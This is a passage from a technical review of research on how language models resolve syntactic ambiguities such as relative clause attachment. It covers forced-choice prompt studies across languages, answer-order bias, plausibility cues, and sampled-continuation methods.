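Text sometimes describes how people understood other text. A character in a novel may say "I thought you meant the teacher", a court may rule on what a clause in a contract refers to, and linguists have published many papers on which noun Spanish readers take an ambiguous clause to describe. A training set of 80 million words from Wikipedia would contain few such descriptions, while one that covers much of the web probably contains many. It is less clear whether training on descriptions of a preference would change the probability a model gives to "was".

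Researchers can also train models partly on human comprehension data, and Davis and van Schijndel mention earlier work that did so with positive results. Developers do something similar on a larger scale when they train chat models further on people's ratings of their answers. If a user asks for a summary of "the reply to the letter that arrived on Monday" and the model summarises the reply to the wrong letter, a rater will probably mark the answer down. That rating carries information about how a reader understood the phrase, although probably few ratings depend on attachment.

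Lam and colleagues tested whether chat models show the difference between writing and reading that Kehler and Rohde describe. People take "He" to mean the subject of the previous sentence more often than they mention that subject next when writing freely. For people, the difference was 16.8 percentage points for verbs like "infuriate" and 35.2 for verbs like "praise". Only six of the sixteen combinations of model and question format showed a difference in the same direction. Llama 3.3 70B with yes-or-no questions was the only one with differences close to the human size, at 20.8 and 31 points.

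All four models are now old, and the study can't show whether ratings had any effect. Lam and colleagues also tried models without instruction tuning, but those didn't follow the instructions reliably enough to compare.

### Editing the training text

An artificial language gives researchers complete control but leaves out most of what a real language contains. Some researchers now edit real text instead, train small models on the edited versions and compare the results. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, studied the choice between "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog". Both are grammatical, so a model can prefer either without making an error, as with attachment. However, this choice is between two wordings with roughly the same meaning, not two readings of one sentence.

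English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first. Yao and colleagues wanted to know whether models learn this from sentences about giving or from English in general. They trained transformers with 125 million parameters on several edited versions of a corpus of about 88 million words, then tested them on 2,000 pairs of sentences. The table gives the correlation between the relative length of the recipient ("the dog") and the preference for putting the recipient first. A more negative number means a stronger tendency to put short phrases first.

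| Training text | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Unedited | −0.43 |
| Each giving sentence in both orders | −0.33 |
| Each giving sentence in the opposite order | +0.03 |
| No giving sentences | −0.24 |
| No giving sentences or similar constructions | −0.22 |

Roughly half of the correlation remained after the researchers removed every sentence of the relevant kind that they could find. They then reordered the phrases in the remaining sentences by length. Models trained on text with short phrases first kept the preference. The preference disappeared in models trained on text with long phrases first, and reversed when each phrase also ended with its main word. It therefore comes partly from the construction itself and partly from the rest of the language.

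Davis and van Schijndel had raised the same possibility for attachment, since there is evidence that how people attach prepositional phrases influences how they attach relative clauses. If networks generalise in this way, a count of relative clauses measures only part of the evidence in a text. That makes it more plausible that text could teach a human preference, but the other constructions might equally favour low attachment. They might also conflict, and Davis and van Schijndel suggest that a network could then rely on recency.

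Models seem to generalise from related constructions more for some phenomena than for others. Yao and colleagues cite work in which preferences such as "peanut butter and jelly" over "jelly and peanut butter" came largely from memorisation. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, LSTMs and simpler models on 10 to 100 million words chosen to resemble what children hear and read, and varied whether the text contained direct examples of the rules under test. The neural networks did better than chance after 10 million words, but they improved less efficiently than children as the amount of text grew. Adding biases proposed by linguists and psychologists improved the models' grammar in general but did not reliably help with these rules. The test items were pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so the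 results may not apply to choices between valid readings.

A model may also have learned a preference that another feature of the language hides. Davis and van Schijndel (2021), in *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning*, found an example of this with the verbs that Kehler and Rohde use. In "the man admired the woman because ___ was there", English BERT gave "she" a score of 0.97 and "he" 0.01, matching people's tendency to look for the reason in the person admired. English and Chinese models showed this verb effect, but Spanish and Italian models showed little or none, although people have similar preferences across languages.

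Spanish and Italian usually leave out subject pronouns, so the models may have avoided putting any pronoun in the blank. To test this, Davis and van Schijndel inserted the missing pronouns into about 4,000 sentences in each language and trained the models a little further on them. The effect of the verb then appeared or grew in four of the five models. Training on the same sentences without the added pronouns did not produce this change. The researchers had excluded the test verbs and alternated the gender of the new pronouns, so the sentences could hardly have taught the models which person each verb favours. When they instead removed subject pronouns from English and Chinese sentences, the effect of the verb weakened.

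The fifth model, the Spanish RuPERTa, showed no effect before or after the additional training. Davis and van Schijndel concluded that it had not learned the preference, although a different kind of training might have brought it out.

The same approach could help with attachment. One could edit Spanish Wikipedia so that high and low attachments are equally common for each type of noun, then train new networks on it. Networks that match their text should score near zero, while networks with a recency bias should still have positive scores. No published study seems to have done this with relative clauses. The editing would have to be thorough, since twenty sentences were enough to create a preference in the artificial language. Yao and colleagues estimated that their search had missed about 2,250 giving sentences, so they added the same number in the opposite order to cancel them out.

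## Experiments that ask models to choose a reading

Testers can use a forced-choice question, unlike a surprisal test, on a sentence that stays ambiguous. The model reads "I saw the daughter of the woman who bought a dress" and must answer "Who bought a dress?" with "the daughter" or "the woman". Psycholinguists have asked people such questions since the 1980s, so a tester can give people and models the same sentences and almost the same task.

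The tester can let the model write its answer, which works even with commercial chat models whose probabilities the tester can't see. The tester can also compute the probability the model assigns to each of the two answers and count the more likely one as its choice.

Neither version depends on agreement, so a model won't seem undecided about attachment just because it often confuses "was" and "were". Researchers can also write relative clauses whose meaning favours one noun, to measure how much world knowledge influences the choice. But the model also has to understand the question, pick an option and follow the required format, and a bias at any of these steps can look like an attachment preference.

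Written answers can also exaggerate a weak preference. If a model assigns a 60% probability to low attachment but always gives its most likely answer, it will choose low attachment every time. Randomly sampling many answers to the same question, or reading the probabilities of the two answers, would show the 60% preference.

### Five models and six languages

Lee and colleagues presented the first of their two forced-choice studies in December 2024. They used 32 sets of four sentences that Hemforth and colleagues had written for human readers in English, Spanish, French and German. GPT-4o translated the sentences into Japanese and Korean, and native speakers or professional translators checked the translations. The sentences in each set differ in whether the relative clause is short or long, and in whether the two nouns it could modify are part of the subject or the object. Two examples are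 "The relative of the actor who drank hated the cameraman" and "The cameraman hated the relative of the actor who too frequently drank".

People in the original study filled in a blank, as in "The ___ had a long gray beard". The models got a prompt closer to a grammar exercise, with instructions to identify the relative clause, then the person it modifies, and to give the "correct or most likely correct" answers. This wording implies that one answer is right and may lead a model to apply a grammatical rule instead of reporting how it understood the sentence.

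The table gives the percentage of high answers:

| Model | English | Spanish | French | German | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.9 | 48.0 | 54.3 | 65.1 | 54.8 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.7 | 88.5 | 81.1 | 93.4 | 51.7 | 13.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.6 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 69.5 | 33.3 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 21.9 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 69.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.8 | 39.1 | 44.0 | 45.9 | 60.0 | 0.0 |

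Every model gave at least 21 percentage points more high-attachment answers in Spanish, French and German than in English, whereas a model that always picked the noun nearest the clause would give none in any language. All five models preferred low attachment in English, as people do. In French, where people preferred high attachment for these sentences, three of the five did too. In Spanish, GPT-4o chose high attachment 22% of the time and Gemini 88%, and which result is human-like depends on which of the disputed human baselines one accepts.

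The Japanese and Korean columns are much less reliable than the others. Lee and colleagues kept an answer only if the model had also identified the relative clause correctly. That removed less than 5% of the answers in each European language, but 57.81% in Japanese and 53.75% in Korean. Five models and 128 sentences give 640 answers per language, so about 270 remain in Japanese and 296 in Korean, fewer than 60 per model on average. The paper reports an overall exclusion rate of 13.68%, which doesn't match the 20.4% average of its rates for the separate languages.

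The sentences that survive this filter may also differ from the rest. Some models answered partly in English, and Llama 3 answered the Korean prompts almost entirely in English. Lee and colleagues suspect that the models translate Korean and Japanese into English internally. That would explain the English-like results in Korean but not the high attachment in Japanese. They suggest that the effect is stronger in Korean because less Korean training text is available. But over half the answers are missing, so the difference between the two languages may just reflect which sentences the models managed to analyze.

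The position of the nouns affected the models much as it affects people. When the nouns were in the subject instead of the object, the odds of high attachment fell by more than half in Spanish, French and German, and did not change significantly in English. Lee and colleagues write that longer clauses tend to increase high attachment in models, as they do in people, but the effect was significant only in Japanese. They pooled the five models in each language, so the statistics don't show whether any particular model responds to position or length.

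### MultiWho

For a second study, Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, built a dataset called MultiWho. It includes plausibility cues, meaning world knowledge that makes one reading likelier without making the other ungrammatical. An English set looks like this:

- The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard (no cue)
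- The doctor met the son of the woman who had a beard (cue for high attachment)
- The doctor met the daughter of the man who had a beard (cue for low attachment)

The 96 sets in each of six languages (English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean) contain 1,728 sentences in total. Both nouns always refer to people, and no grammatical ending shows which of them the clause describes. Some cues rely on age or profession instead of sex, as in "the brother of the baby who was driving a car".

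Sixty-five native English speakers read the English sentences, each followed by a question with two possible answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B answered the same kind of question in all six languages and had to reply with just "1" or "2". Each model answered every question three times, with the two nouns listed in sentence order, reverse order and random order. Only seven of the 15,552 responses were unusable.

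For English sentences without a cue, people chose high attachment 26.8% of the time and the models 15.4% to 19.7% of the time. Both preferred low attachment, but the models chose it more often. Their underlying preference may not be stronger, because written answers can exaggerate a weak preference. The human rate is well below the roughly 40% that Grillo and colleagues report from earlier English studies, which shows why it was worth testing people on the same sentences.

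### Languages and the order of the answers

For the sentences without cues, Lee and colleagues conclude that the models preferred low attachment in every language, with Llama in Russian as the one notable exception, and that the order of the answers made little difference. Their results don't support either conclusion very well.

Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of high answers when the high noun was option 1, then the percentage when it was option 2. The printed results list the nouns by sentence order, so the high noun comes first in English but last in Korean.

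| Language | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.4 / 23.2 | 14.7 / 25.3 | 10.5 / 20.0 |
| Chinese | 4.2 / 8.3 | 8.3 / 11.5 | 22.9 / 29.2 |
| Japanese | 9.4 / 37.5 | 39.6 / 28.1 | 35.4 / 45.8 |
| Korean | 3.1 / 21.9 | 28.1 / 30.2 | 55.2 / 22.9 |
| Russian | 24.0 / 39.6 | 38.5 / 55.2 | 57.3 / 59.4 |
| Spanish | 14.6 / 37.5 | 32.3 / 47.9 | 49.5 / 62.5 |

Low attachment is more common overall, but Llama favored high attachment in both Spanish and Russian, choosing it 56% and 58% of the time, respectively, across the three answer orders. Llama in Korean and GPT-4o in Russian also each chose high attachment more than half the time with one order of answers.

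Lee and colleagues treat English and Chinese as languages in which people prefer low attachment, and the other four as languages in which people prefer high attachment. Averaged over the three orders, every model gave more high answers in each of those four than in English or Chinese, with one exception: Claude gave 13.9% in Korean and 15.4% in English. According to the regression in the paper's appendix, the odds of a high answer were about four times as great in Spanish as in English. The models usually give high answers less than half the time, but the differences between languages nearly match the human labels.

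This ranking could partly reflect differences between the sentences used in each language. Many cues don't work in every culture, so the researchers adapted the sentences instead of translating them, and some versions ended up very different from the English. A Spanish speaker might give more high answers to the Spanish sentences than an English speaker gives to the English ones just because the sentences differ. The human experiment didn't test this because only English speakers took part.

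The order of the answers clearly matters. In sixteen of the eighteen combinations of model and language, high answers were more frequent when the high noun was option 2. The average difference between the two orders is 13 percentage points. The largest is in Korean, where Llama's share of high answers went from 22.9% to 55.2% when the answers switched places. Those shares are 22 and 53 of the 96 sentences, so Llama must have changed its answer for at least 31.

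Such a bias pulls the score toward 50%, even after averaging over the two orders of the options. Suppose a model picks option 2 without regard to the sentence 20% of the time, and otherwise chooses the high noun 30% of the time. It will choose the high noun 0.8 × 30% = 24% of the time when that noun is option 1, and 24% + 20% = 44% of the time when it is option 2. The average is 34%, compared with the true rate of 30%. Dividing the lower rate by one minus the difference between the two rates gives the true rate, since 0.24 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.3.

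If the real models worked this way, Llama's underlying high-attachment rate would be 57% in Spanish and 34% in Korean, and Claude's would be 13% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that the order bias doesn't depend on the sentence. But a model is probably easier to sway when it has no firm preference, which would make these estimates less accurate.

The wording of the question and the choice of sentences may matter even more than the order of the answers. Both studies tested GPT-4o, and its share of high answers rose from 1% with Hemforth's sentences to 20% with MultiWho in English, from 22% to 40% in Spanish, and from 4% to 28% in Korean. In Japanese it fell from 70% to 33%. The first study doesn't identify the exact version, and its Japanese and Korean figures are not very reliable, but the English and Spanish differences are hard to attribute to chance. Reports of GPT-4o's attachment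 preference in a language therefore need to include the sentences and the prompt.

### Plausibility cues in English

Lee and colleagues conclude that the models in MultiWho follow world knowledge rigidly, while people are more flexible. The percentages of high answers in English are:

| | Cue for low | No cue | Cue for high |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 26.8 | 64.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | 15.4 | 72.6 |
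| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 19.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.6 | 15.7 | 57.5 |

The difference between the outer columns measures how far the cues moved the answers: about 53 percentage points for people, 73 for Claude, 72 for GPT-4o and 53 for Llama. Claude and GPT-4o responded to the cues more than people did, and Llama about as much. When the cue favoured high attachment, even the most responsive model went against it in about a quarter of the sentences, so "rigid" seems too strong. All three models kept much of their usual preference for the nearer noun.

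People may also be less flexible than their answers suggest. For "Mr. Johnson visited the baby of the mother who was in a stroller", many people said that the mother was in the stroller. Lee and colleagues take such answers as a sign that people can accept unusual situations. They also mention "good-enough" processing, in which readers settle for a rough interpretation. This seems to explain the stroller answers better, since someone who had imagined the scene would be unlikely to choose the mother.

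Some of the difference between people and models may come from how the researchers made the sentences. They used GPT-4o and Claude to suggest material, and GPT-4o to check whether the cues worked. For instance, they changed "schoolfriend" to "brother" after GPT-4o responded that a schoolfriend would be too old to be learning to use the potty. This check favours cues that GPT-4o recognises, which makes it less surprising that GPT-4o later followed them. Llama, which was not used to make the sentences, was the least responsive of the three models to cues for high attachment. However, people made the final decisions about the sentences, and the researchers found GPT-4o's checks inconsistent, so the effect may be small.

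People and models often failed on the same items. In 18 cases, all three models gave the answer that the cue was meant to discourage. In 11 of those cases, at least ten of the roughly 22 people who saw each sentence did the same, and in only one case did nobody do so. Lee and colleagues propose using models to find sentences that will divide human readers, which seems sensible. The shared failures also suggest that models and people respond to cues in at least partly similar ways.

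The order of the answer options also affected these results. In Japanese, Claude followed the cue for high attachment 76% of the time when the high noun was option 2 but only 52% when it was option 1. A study that used a single order could have reported a strong or a modest effect of plausibility, depending on the order it used.

*Missing the cues* reports different results for the same two model families. It tested eight commercial models from the Claude 3, Claude 3.5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o generations on English sentences. All eight strongly preferred low attachment when there was no cue. When world knowledge made the low reading implausible, the Claude 3.5 models often switched to high attachment, but the GPT models rarely did. The prompt format also changed the models' preferences.

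In MultiWho, by contrast, GPT-4o chose high attachment for 74.3% of English sentences with a cue for it, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two studies' results therefore differ on how much GPT models use plausibility, even though both tested GPT-4o models in English. Differences in the prompts or in the strength of the cues could explain this. Both studies found that the way the question was presented affected the results.

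### Plausibility cues in Turkish

Karakaş used weaker cues in Turkish. One sentence means "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong". Either person could have run away, but the model is more likely to avoid reporters. Both readings of Karakaş's sentences had to remain possible, so that people couldn't reject one as absurd. In MultiWho, by contrast, some of the discouraged readings are close to impossible, such as a baby driving a car.

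There were 40 sentences, half with a cue for high attachment and half with a cue for low. Of the 102 native speakers recruited, 86 remained after those with unusually long or short average response times were excluded. They chose high attachment 65.2% of the time when the cue favoured it and 26.3% when the cue favoured low attachment. In a logistic regression, a cue for high rather than low attachment raised the log-odds of a high answer by 1.65 (standard error 0.11), making the odds 5.2 times as high. Other people had rated the plausibility of the readings beforehand, and their ratings predicted the answers well across sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

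The models did not answer a question. Instead, the likelier of two short continuations, one for each reading, counted as a model's choice. The percentages of high choices are:

| | Cue for low | Cue for high | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.3 | 65.2 | +38.9 |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Qwen3-30B | 90 | 70 | −20 |

Qwen3 was tested on only 20 of the 40 sentences, and its 90% and 70% are nine and seven sentences out of ten. The cue did not significantly affect these choices in any of the three models, partly because the samples were small. If Qwen3's chances of a high choice had been the same as people's, 65% and 26%, the statistical test would have detected the difference only about 23% of the time.

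The scoring method should have made a human-like effect easier to find, though, because it counts each continuation pair as a high or low choice no matter how small the difference in score. A model that slightly favoured the more plausible reading in every sentence would have scored 100% and 0%, a change of 100 points. The results for the two smaller models therefore suggest that they barely used these cues, at least in a way that the continuations could reveal.

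Karakaş also compared the sizes of the differences between the two continuations for Qwen3. The model favoured the high continuation more in sentences whose cue pointed to low attachment, with a statistically significant gap of 5.74 natural-log units (95% interval 1.15 to 9.96). This gap seems too large to come from the model using plausibility backwards. The scores are averages per word piece, so a gap of 5.74 means that the typical probability ratio for a single piece changed by a factor of about 310. A slight difference in who is likely to run from reporters could hardly have such an effect. Differences in the wording of the continuations seem a more likely cause, especially with only ten sentences of each kind.

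Scoring each continuation after a neutral sentence as well, and subtracting that score, would remove much of the effect of rare words or awkward phrasing. It would also help to ask the language models directly whether a model or a bodyguard is more likely to run from reporters. Karakaş argues that language models may have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it when they have to choose a structure. Without this control, researchers cannot tell whether a small Turkish language model has failed in this way or lacks the knowledge.

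### Why the studies disagree about plausibility

Cues shifted the readings that MultiWho's models chose at least as much as they shifted people's, but in the Turkish study they hardly shifted the models' readings or shifted them the wrong way. The studies differ in language, model size, scoring method and the strength of the cues, and no published experiment seems to have varied these one at a time. The existing results still make some explanations for the difference more likely than others.

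Differences between languages probably don't fully explain the conflicting results. Karakaş suggests that Turkish is hard for models because the relative clause comes before both nouns and much of the grammar is in long chains of suffixes, which models may split in unhelpful places. Korean and Japanese also put the clause first and use many suffixes, yet the cues in MultiWho changed GPT-4o's share of high answers by about 70 percentage points in each, nearly as much as in English. Turkish might still be harder because models have seen less of it, but studies of GPT models disagree even within English.

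Model size is a more plausible explanation for part of the difference. The Turkish GPT-2 and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model are much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen3-30B has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them for each word piece. It is one of the better open models on a general Turkish benchmark, with 73.4 points against 78.6 for the leader, so poor Turkish is a less convincing explanation for its result. However, *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?* (Cao and Schuler, 2025) found that larger models were worse at resolving one kind of temporary ambiguity.

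The scoring method probably matters a good deal. A question such as "Who had a beard?" draws attention to the fact that the cue concerns, and an instruction-tuned model has been trained extensively to answer questions sensibly. Comparing continuations doesn't prompt the model to work out who did what, and differences in wording add noise. Karakaş makes a similar point about common-sense benchmarks, which usually ask for the relevant knowledge directly.

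Even without plausibility cues, prompting a model and measuring its surprisal can give different impressions of which reading it prefers. In 2024, Elsayed Issa and Noureddine Atouf used prompts to test how language models attach relative clauses in Arabic. Kamerath and De Santo contrast the Arabic results with their own surprisal test in Italian, which found no attachment preference. They suggest exploring the difference in method. The languages and models also differ, so the comparison can't show that prompting creates a preference or that surprisal misses one.

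The design of the cues is probably the other main reason. MultiWho's cues had a stronger effect on people's answers, changing the log-odds of high attachment by about 2.6, compared with 1.65 in Turkish. A language model might reject a reading in which a woman has a beard or a baby is driving, but still be insensitive to the difference between a fashion model and a bodyguard. If so, the two sets of results are compatible, and language models use world knowledge more reliably to exclude absurd readings than to weigh two reasonable ones.

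Exchanging the methods would test this. A researcher could ask a large chat model about the Turkish sentences, presenting the answers in both orders, and score the two answers to MultiWho's questions by probability. If the large model followed the gentle cues when asked directly, the earlier models probably failed on Turkish because of the scoring method or their size. If it didn't, the weakness of the cues would be the better explanation.

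### Newer models and models that reason first

Most of these results come from models several generations behind the best models of late 2026. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama models date from 2024. The Turkish study's version of Qwen3 is newer, from July 2025. The English preference for low attachment has appeared in every chat model tested so far, so it may well persist, but it would be risky to assume the same about the results for other languages or for plausibility.

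In a more recent study, *Processing Effects of Code-Switching in Humans and LLMs*, Sokolova, Moskvina and Mirio e Silva tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 40 times on a set of sentences like "Bill arrested the friend of the neighbor that was drinking coffee". GPT-4.1 almost always chose low attachment in both English and Spanish. DeepSeek preferred low attachment in English but had no stable preference in Spanish. Repeating the test shows how consistent a model is, which a single written answer can't show, but it doesn't make up for a narrow choice of sentences.

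The study mainly tested what happens when a sentence changes language halfway through. If readers imagine a pause at the change, a switch just before the relative clause should favour high attachment, and a switch before "of the neighbor" should favour low attachment. Bilingual readers generally preferred low attachment, but their choices shifted modestly in the expected direction. GPT-4.1 responded to the position of the switch only when the sentence went from Spanish to English. DeepSeek responded in both language directions, but when the sentence went from English to Spanish, the effect was the opposite of the prediction. DeepSeek also produced more faulty responses to mixed sentences (6.03%) than to sentences in one language (1.48%). The switch evidently affects the models, but not as consistently as it appears to affect people.

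No published forced-choice test of relative clause attachment seems to have used a model that reasons before it answers. The Turkish study includes a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning, but it scored the continuations without letting the model reason first. The closest example is an informal trial on the linguistics blog Language Log in 2025. When asked to draw a parse tree for "They cancelled the ceremony to honor Tom Hanks", GPT-5 reasoned for 25 seconds, identified a "classic attachment ambiguity" and drew two trees. In the tree it marked as most natural, the purpose of the ceremony is to honour Hanks.

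Related research suggests that reasoning could change how plausibility affects models' answers, and that the change differs between models. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, which are hard to follow but have only one correct reading. On the easy questions about the most complex sentences, reasoning improved Claude's accuracy by 48.9 percentage points on implausible sentences and 13.7 points on plausible ones, so Claude relied less on plausibility when it reasoned. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that reasoning also helps sufficiently large models with other difficult sentences, including garden-path ones.

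It is unclear which of these patterns would carry over to attachment, where no single structure is correct. A model might use the extra reasoning to work out details of the situation, which would strengthen the effect of plausibility. It might also identify both readings and choose almost at random when neither is more plausible. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off, using the same sentences and both answer orders, would show which of these happens.

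In such a test, a model that reasons may recognise sentences like "the servant of the actress who was on the balcony", which are famous in linguistics, and recall that English speakers are supposed to prefer low attachment. Its answer would then reflect its knowledge of the literature rather than its own reading of the sentence. This was less of a problem with older models. Changing the nouns would not help, because the construction itself is familiar. A tester could instead ask for a Spanish translation of "the brother of the actress who was divorced", without mentioning the ambiguity. The model would normally have to choose between "divorciado" for the brother and "divorciada" for the actress, which would show which reading it had adopted.

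## Sampled continuations and questions about whether a sentence is ambiguous

A forced-choice question makes a model choose one reading. The answer can't show whether the model gave the other reading any weight, or could have described it if asked. Researchers investigate the weighting by having models continue an ambiguous opening many times, and the ability to describe the other reading by asking models directly whether a sentence is ambiguous.

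### Counting the readings in sampled text

Aina and Linzen tested GPT-2 and the English LSTM from the study by Gulordava and colleagues. One of their openings is "The employees understood the contract ...". As with "The audience knew the band ...", the last noun may be the object or the subject of a new clause ("would be changed very soon"). The procedure has four steps:

1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The computer draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, then cuts the text off at the end of the sentence.
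2. The computer produces 100 continuations of each opening in this way.
3. A parser, which is a program that labels grammatical roles, marks "contract" in each continuation as an object or a subject.
4. The share of continuations with a given label is the estimated probability of that reading.

As a formula:

P̂(reading | opening) = continuations with that reading / all classified continuations

The standard error of such a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 continuations and a true probability of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05, so a model with no preference would usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. With a true probability of 0.03, the standard error is only 0.017, but about 1 in 20 sets of 100 continuations would contain no example of the rarer reading.

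The table gives the average probability of the second reading over the 20 or so openings of each type:

| Opening | Second reading | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employees understood the contract ... | "contract" starts a new clause | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Even though the band left the party ... | "party" starts the main clause | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Mary thinks that the pants suit ... | "suit" is a verb | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |

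Both models usually treated the contract as the object, but they also produced the other reading, which was more common for a few openings. The noun/verb results varied so much between openings that the average means little.

In the sentences about the band, the second reading is so rare that parser errors matter. Linguists checked 80 of GPT-2's continuations for each type of ambiguity, and the parser agreed with them on 99% for the first type, 95% for the second and 91% for the third. A 5% disagreement rate is larger than the 0.03 being measured. But GPT-2 did produce some clear examples, such as continuing "In case the executive forgot the assistant" with "explains the recommendations to this memo", which makes the assistant the subject.

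The network is in the same state every time it reaches the end of the opening, so the variety in the continuations comes entirely from the random draws. A single state therefore allows both readings. One could not conclude the same from a group of people who split 73 to 27, since each person might have had only one reading in mind.

However, the first word sampled often determines the reading. For example, "would" after "the contract" fits only a new clause. The method therefore largely adds up the probabilities of the next words that fit each reading, and it doesn't show that the network builds two structures. This explains why the results agree with surprisal. The more often a model started a new clause in its continuations, the less extra surprisal it had at the disambiguating word, with rank correlations of −0.70 for GPT-2 and −0.81 for the LSTM. Sampling still has the advantage that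 the tester doesn't have to choose the disambiguating word in advance.

The results also depend on how words are sampled. Many systems sample only from the most likely words, which makes the text more fluent. When Aina and Linzen sampled only from the top words that together made up 60% of the probability, GPT-2's share of new clauses fell from 0.27 to 0.22. Testing with such settings overstates how strongly a model's probabilities favor its preferred reading.

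### Errors after the disambiguating word

Aina and Linzen also gave the models openings that allow only one reading. Adding "that" before "the contract", or "would" after it, raised the share of continuations in which "the contract" was the subject of a new clause to almost 1, and the continuations showed no sign of confusion.

The models also chose the right reading for sentences like the one about the band, but the resulting sentences were not always grammatical. GPT-2 wrote "As the couple danced the tango began, the paparazzi swooned." The tango is correctly the subject of "began", so "the tango began" should be the main clause. But GPT-2 added another main clause, "the paparazzi swooned", as if "as the couple danced the tango" were still one unit. Aina and Linzen estimate that 25% of GPT-2's continuations and 8% of the LSTM's had this error when the opening had a disambiguating verb but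 no comma.

These sentences almost disappeared when the opening had a comma after "danced", so the missing comma evidently caused most of them, although they could also be read as two main clauses joined by a comma, which is only a punctuation mistake. Aina and Linzen give the rate with the comma after "danced" as 0.01%, which would be less than one continuation in the whole set and may be a slip for 1%. Either figure is far below 25%.

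In the noun/verb sentences, the models sometimes failed to use the disambiguating word. In "this desert trains", "trains" has to be a verb because "this" can't go with a plural noun, but one of GPT-2's continuations was "are closed". The LSTM did worse than GPT-2 on these openings. Aina and Linzen suggest that the models either lost track of number or could not override their usual preference for the noun. Losing track of number would be the kind of agreement failure that grammaticality tests detect.

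### Larger models and typing errors

GPT-2 is larger than the LSTM and was trained on far more text, yet it produced more of the sentences with an extra main clause. Cao and Schuler found a similar pattern in five model families: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, Pythia and Llama 2. Their 30 openings resemble "The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay that the bill ...". At first, "that he had arranged to pay" seems to be what the householder said, but the next words show that it is a relative clause identifying the builder. What the householder said begins with "that the bill" and might continue "was fair".

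"The bill" is the subject of a clause in a grammatical continuation and the thing to be paid in an ungrammatical one, such as "that the bill in two weeks". Cao and Schuler sampled 50 continuations of each opening from each model and sorted them with a parser, which was right about 98 of the 100 they checked. The share of grammatical continuations fell as the models got larger.

They tested this trend by shuffling the continuations among the models 10,000 times, and fewer than 0.5% of the shuffles produced a trend as strong. This test is too lenient because shuffling removes every difference between the models, so the observed trend can stand out just because the models differ in other ways, such as their training text. Shuffling the sizes among the models would be a stricter test.

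A second experiment gave a reason for the trend. Cao and Schuler shortened the openings to "The householder had arranged to pay that the bill ...", which has no obvious grammatical ending. Larger models tended to continue as if "that" were a typo, for example with "to the landlord". Smaller models tended to ignore the earlier words and start a new clause with "the bill".

A small model could do well in the first experiment by forgetting everything before "that the bill", which is a kind of recency bias. Cao and Schuler therefore say that their result does not mean smaller models resolve ambiguities better.

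The larger models' errors may not be failures to weigh the readings either. Text from the web contains many errors, so a model trained to predict it should assign them some probability. Suppose that after "to pay", a model gives the relative clause reading a weight of 1/1,000, and that "that the" follows with probability 1/2 under this reading. Suppose also that a writer with the ordinary reading in mind types "that the" by mistake with probability 1/1,000. The probability of "that the" is then 0.0005 from the relative clause and about 0.001 from the typing error, so two-thirds of the continuations after "that the" should be ungrammatical. If such typing errors were ten times rarer, only about a sixth should be ungrammatical.

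Still, the larger models found the grammatical reading less often, which matters in practice because a user who typed the sentence correctly would want the model to find it. The experiments don't show that these models were worse at revising a structure when they treated the words as the ones the user intended.

A third experiment did not use sampling. Its sentences began with text like "David's father told the builder that David's mother had arranged to pay" and ended with "was proud of himself" or "was proud of herself". Only "himself" is correct, because the father did the telling. Larger models again chose correctly less often, but the trend was weak (p < 0.1), and the typing-error explanation could apply here too. Cao and Schuler also noticed that the two Llama 2 models did about as well as the smaller GPT-2 and OPT models, so the trend may reverse at larger sizes. Even the newest of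 these models dates from 2023.

More recent evidence comes from the sentence after the ambiguous one. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested 24 models with up to 70 billion parameters. A model first read a sentence such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", in which the deer at first seems to be what the man hunted. Twelve of the models then continued a new fragment, such as "While the nurse washed". Ding counted how often they gave "washed" an object, and compared four versions of the first sentence:

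effect = (hunted, no comma − slept, no comma) − (hunted, comma − slept, comma)

"Slept" can't take an object and the comma prevents the object reading, so the effect reflects only what happens when a model has to abandon that reading. The effect averaged 5 percentage points, so the abandoned reading still influenced what the models wrote next.

This doesn't mean that the models misunderstood the first sentence. Ding also found an opposite effect when measuring surprisal. The more surprising the disambiguating word had been, the less the models expected an object in a later sentence of the same kind. Both the abandoned structure and the correct one seem to affect later text.

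### Translations of whole sentences

Continuations are less useful for a globally ambiguous sentence, because the text that follows may never reveal who was divorced. A translation can reveal it if the two readings must be worded differently in the other language. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 English translations of each Chinese sentence.

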